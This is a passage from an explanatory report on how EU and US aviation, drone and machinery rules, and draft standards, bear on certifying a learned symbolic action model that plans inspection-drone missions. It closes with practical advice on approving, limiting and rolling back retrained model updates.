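The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed technical requirements for AI but has not finished them. It published the proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act (EASA, 2026). Public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not published its responses (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A later proposal will adapt the general framework to particular parts of aviation. EASA expects the work to affect makers of unmanned aircraft, among others.

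With the November proposal, EASA aims to give the industry technical guidance that matches the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, according to Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site. It is not obvious which of EASA's categories of AI covers the inspection drone's planning software. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, defines machine learning as algorithms that improve with data and includes logical inference and search in the knowledge-based category. SAM learns from data and a planner then searches the result, so together they look like what Waller calls hybrid AI. The slides do not mention learned action models.

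Guidance on symbolic AI exists only in draft. In June 2026 EASA released a new version of its concept paper that adds guidance on symbolic AI, reinforcement learning and advanced automation, in which the human may be remote or absent. Comments on the draft closed on 12 August. A concept paper is guidance and creates no legal duties.

EASA's paper for Asian and Pacific regulators lists the kinds of evidence the agency expects: representative data, testing in normal and abnormal conditions, control over software versions, and monitoring for drift after deployment. EASA warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough and suggests asking whether the person's expected role is realistic. It also proposes that AI tools used by approved organisations may need no qualification of their own if someone fully and independently verifies their output. By that reasoning, a validator could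 relieve the operator of proving the planner correct, but not of proving SAM correct, since no program can fully verify a learned model against the real world.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's earlier guidance also allowed only offline supervised learning at first, and allowed no learned items at assurance levels A and B, the two most demanding in aviation. Any change to the platform that runs the model or to the development environment requires an analysis of which evidence the developer must produce again.

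Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947, which is already binding, divides drone flights into open, specific and certified categories according to risk. An inspection beyond the pilot's sight normally falls into the specific category, where the operator must either obtain an authorisation based on a risk assessment or follow a standard scenario. Significant changes to the operation or its safety measures require an updated authorisation. Under the regulation, a flight counts as autonomous only if the remote pilot cannot intervene, and even then the operator must assign responsibility for every phase. The regulation has no specific requirements for learned action models, so the operator has to cover such a model in the general risk assessment.

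Engineers also lack a finished industry standard. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aerospace standards, are drafting ARP6983/ED-324 for aeronautical systems that use machine learning. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A separate report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027. None of the listed planned documents is on symbolic models. Until the standard is published, developers cannot cite it as a settled way to handle data, updates or human factors.

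In the United States, most commercial drones need an individual waiver to fly beyond the pilot's sight, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published Part 108, a proposed rule for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight, on 7 August 2025. Its legal deadline for the final rule is 7 December 2026. As of 3 December, the rule had been under federal review since 10 July (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

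Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations* reports that flights under the proposal would stay at or below 400 feet and start from access-controlled locations with boundaries approved by the FAA. Manufacturers would declare that their aircraft meet accepted standards, an operations supervisor would be responsible for the whole operation, and flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft. The proposal creates no separate approval for learned action models, so much of what a manufacturer would have to show about a learned component or a software update would depend on the accepted standards.

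Part 108 could also add a hazard to the vocabulary. Ryan notes that crewed aircraft not broadcasting their position would have to give way to drones in some circumstances, but not near airports or over the most densely populated areas. A drone that detects other aircraft only from their broadcasts cannot detect those without transmitters, so "no aircraft detected" does not mean that the air is clear.

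The FAA's approach to AI in general is to learn from individual projects. Its 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep adapting. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that initial approvals will focus on learned systems. In an early project, Collins Aerospace and the FAA agreed on a way to approve a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to a pilot. They chose this application because errors would have minor consequences. A planner that directs an unattended drone would be much harder to approve.

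### Rules for robots on the ground

The EU Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, is already law and will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess systems that ensure safety functions and have "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It is debatable whether that phrase covers a model that a developer trains once and then freezes, and whether an action model for planning ensures a safety function at all. If a fixed scanner stops a robot arm whenever a person comes near, the scanner performs the safety function, and the learned model only decides what the arm does the rest of the time.

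The regulation also requires machines of this kind to stay within their defined task and movement space, and people to be able to correct them at any time to keep them safe. An unplanned digital change can count as a substantial modification if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk in a way that calls for further protective measures. Whoever makes the change then takes on the manufacturer's duties. The regulation does not mention learned action models.

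The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations take effect in stages. Under the text adopted that year, an AI safety component of a machine counts as high-risk if machinery law requires an outside assessment. The developer must then manage risks, justify the data and design for effective human oversight. A substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the first one already covered it. The 2024 text applied these duties to regulated products from 2 August 2027, but the European Commission proposed changes to the timetable in November 2025, so manufacturers need to work from the amended text. The Act's definition of AI covers learning from data and reasoning with symbols, but the Act has no rules specific to learned action models.

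ISO 10218, the voluntary safety standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. It does not cover airborne robots. One part covers the robot and the other covers the complete installation, including its fences, tools and controls. Its requirements for functions such as emergency stops and limits on speed and force apply however the robot chooses its movements. Stopping can also cause harm, for example if the arm is holding a container of acid at an angle. The standard has no specific provisions for learned action models. An installer who changes the robot's task has to reassess the risks, and a new action model can change the task without any change to the hardware.

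### Approving a retrained model

The clearest practical advantage of a symbolic model is that an engineer can show a regulator what an update has changed. Suppose a year of new flights lets SAM delete the precondition "the destination is not inspected". The new PDDL file differs from the old one by a single line, which the engineer can read and trace to the flights that caused the deletion. Retraining a neural network, by contrast, may change millions of weights.

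A small change to the file can still have large effects. The drone can now make return visits, so the planner will produce kinds of missions that nobody has tested. The engineer has to repeat the model checks, rerun the planner on the old test missions and fly those whose plans have changed. Evidence from earlier tests of the anemometer and the geofence still applies if the new routes stay within the conditions those tests covered.

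The operator and the regulator could agree in advance which updates need no new approval. The agreement might let SAM delete preconditions about past inspections after three successful flights on different days. It could also require an engineer to approve the deletion of any precondition on the hazard list, including calm(to) and charged(d). Without this rule, one faulty anemometer could cause a routine update to delete the wind precondition. Learned effects need the same protection, because a false reading can also lead SAM to learn that an action calms the wind.

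Each model update should be a separate, numbered release that the operator can withdraw. Going back to the previous version makes sense when new data have corrupted the model. It does not help if the aircraft has changed, because the previous version describes the aircraft as it was before the change. If a drone fails on a flight that both versions allow, the operator has to restrict or ground the fleet until someone finds the false premise.
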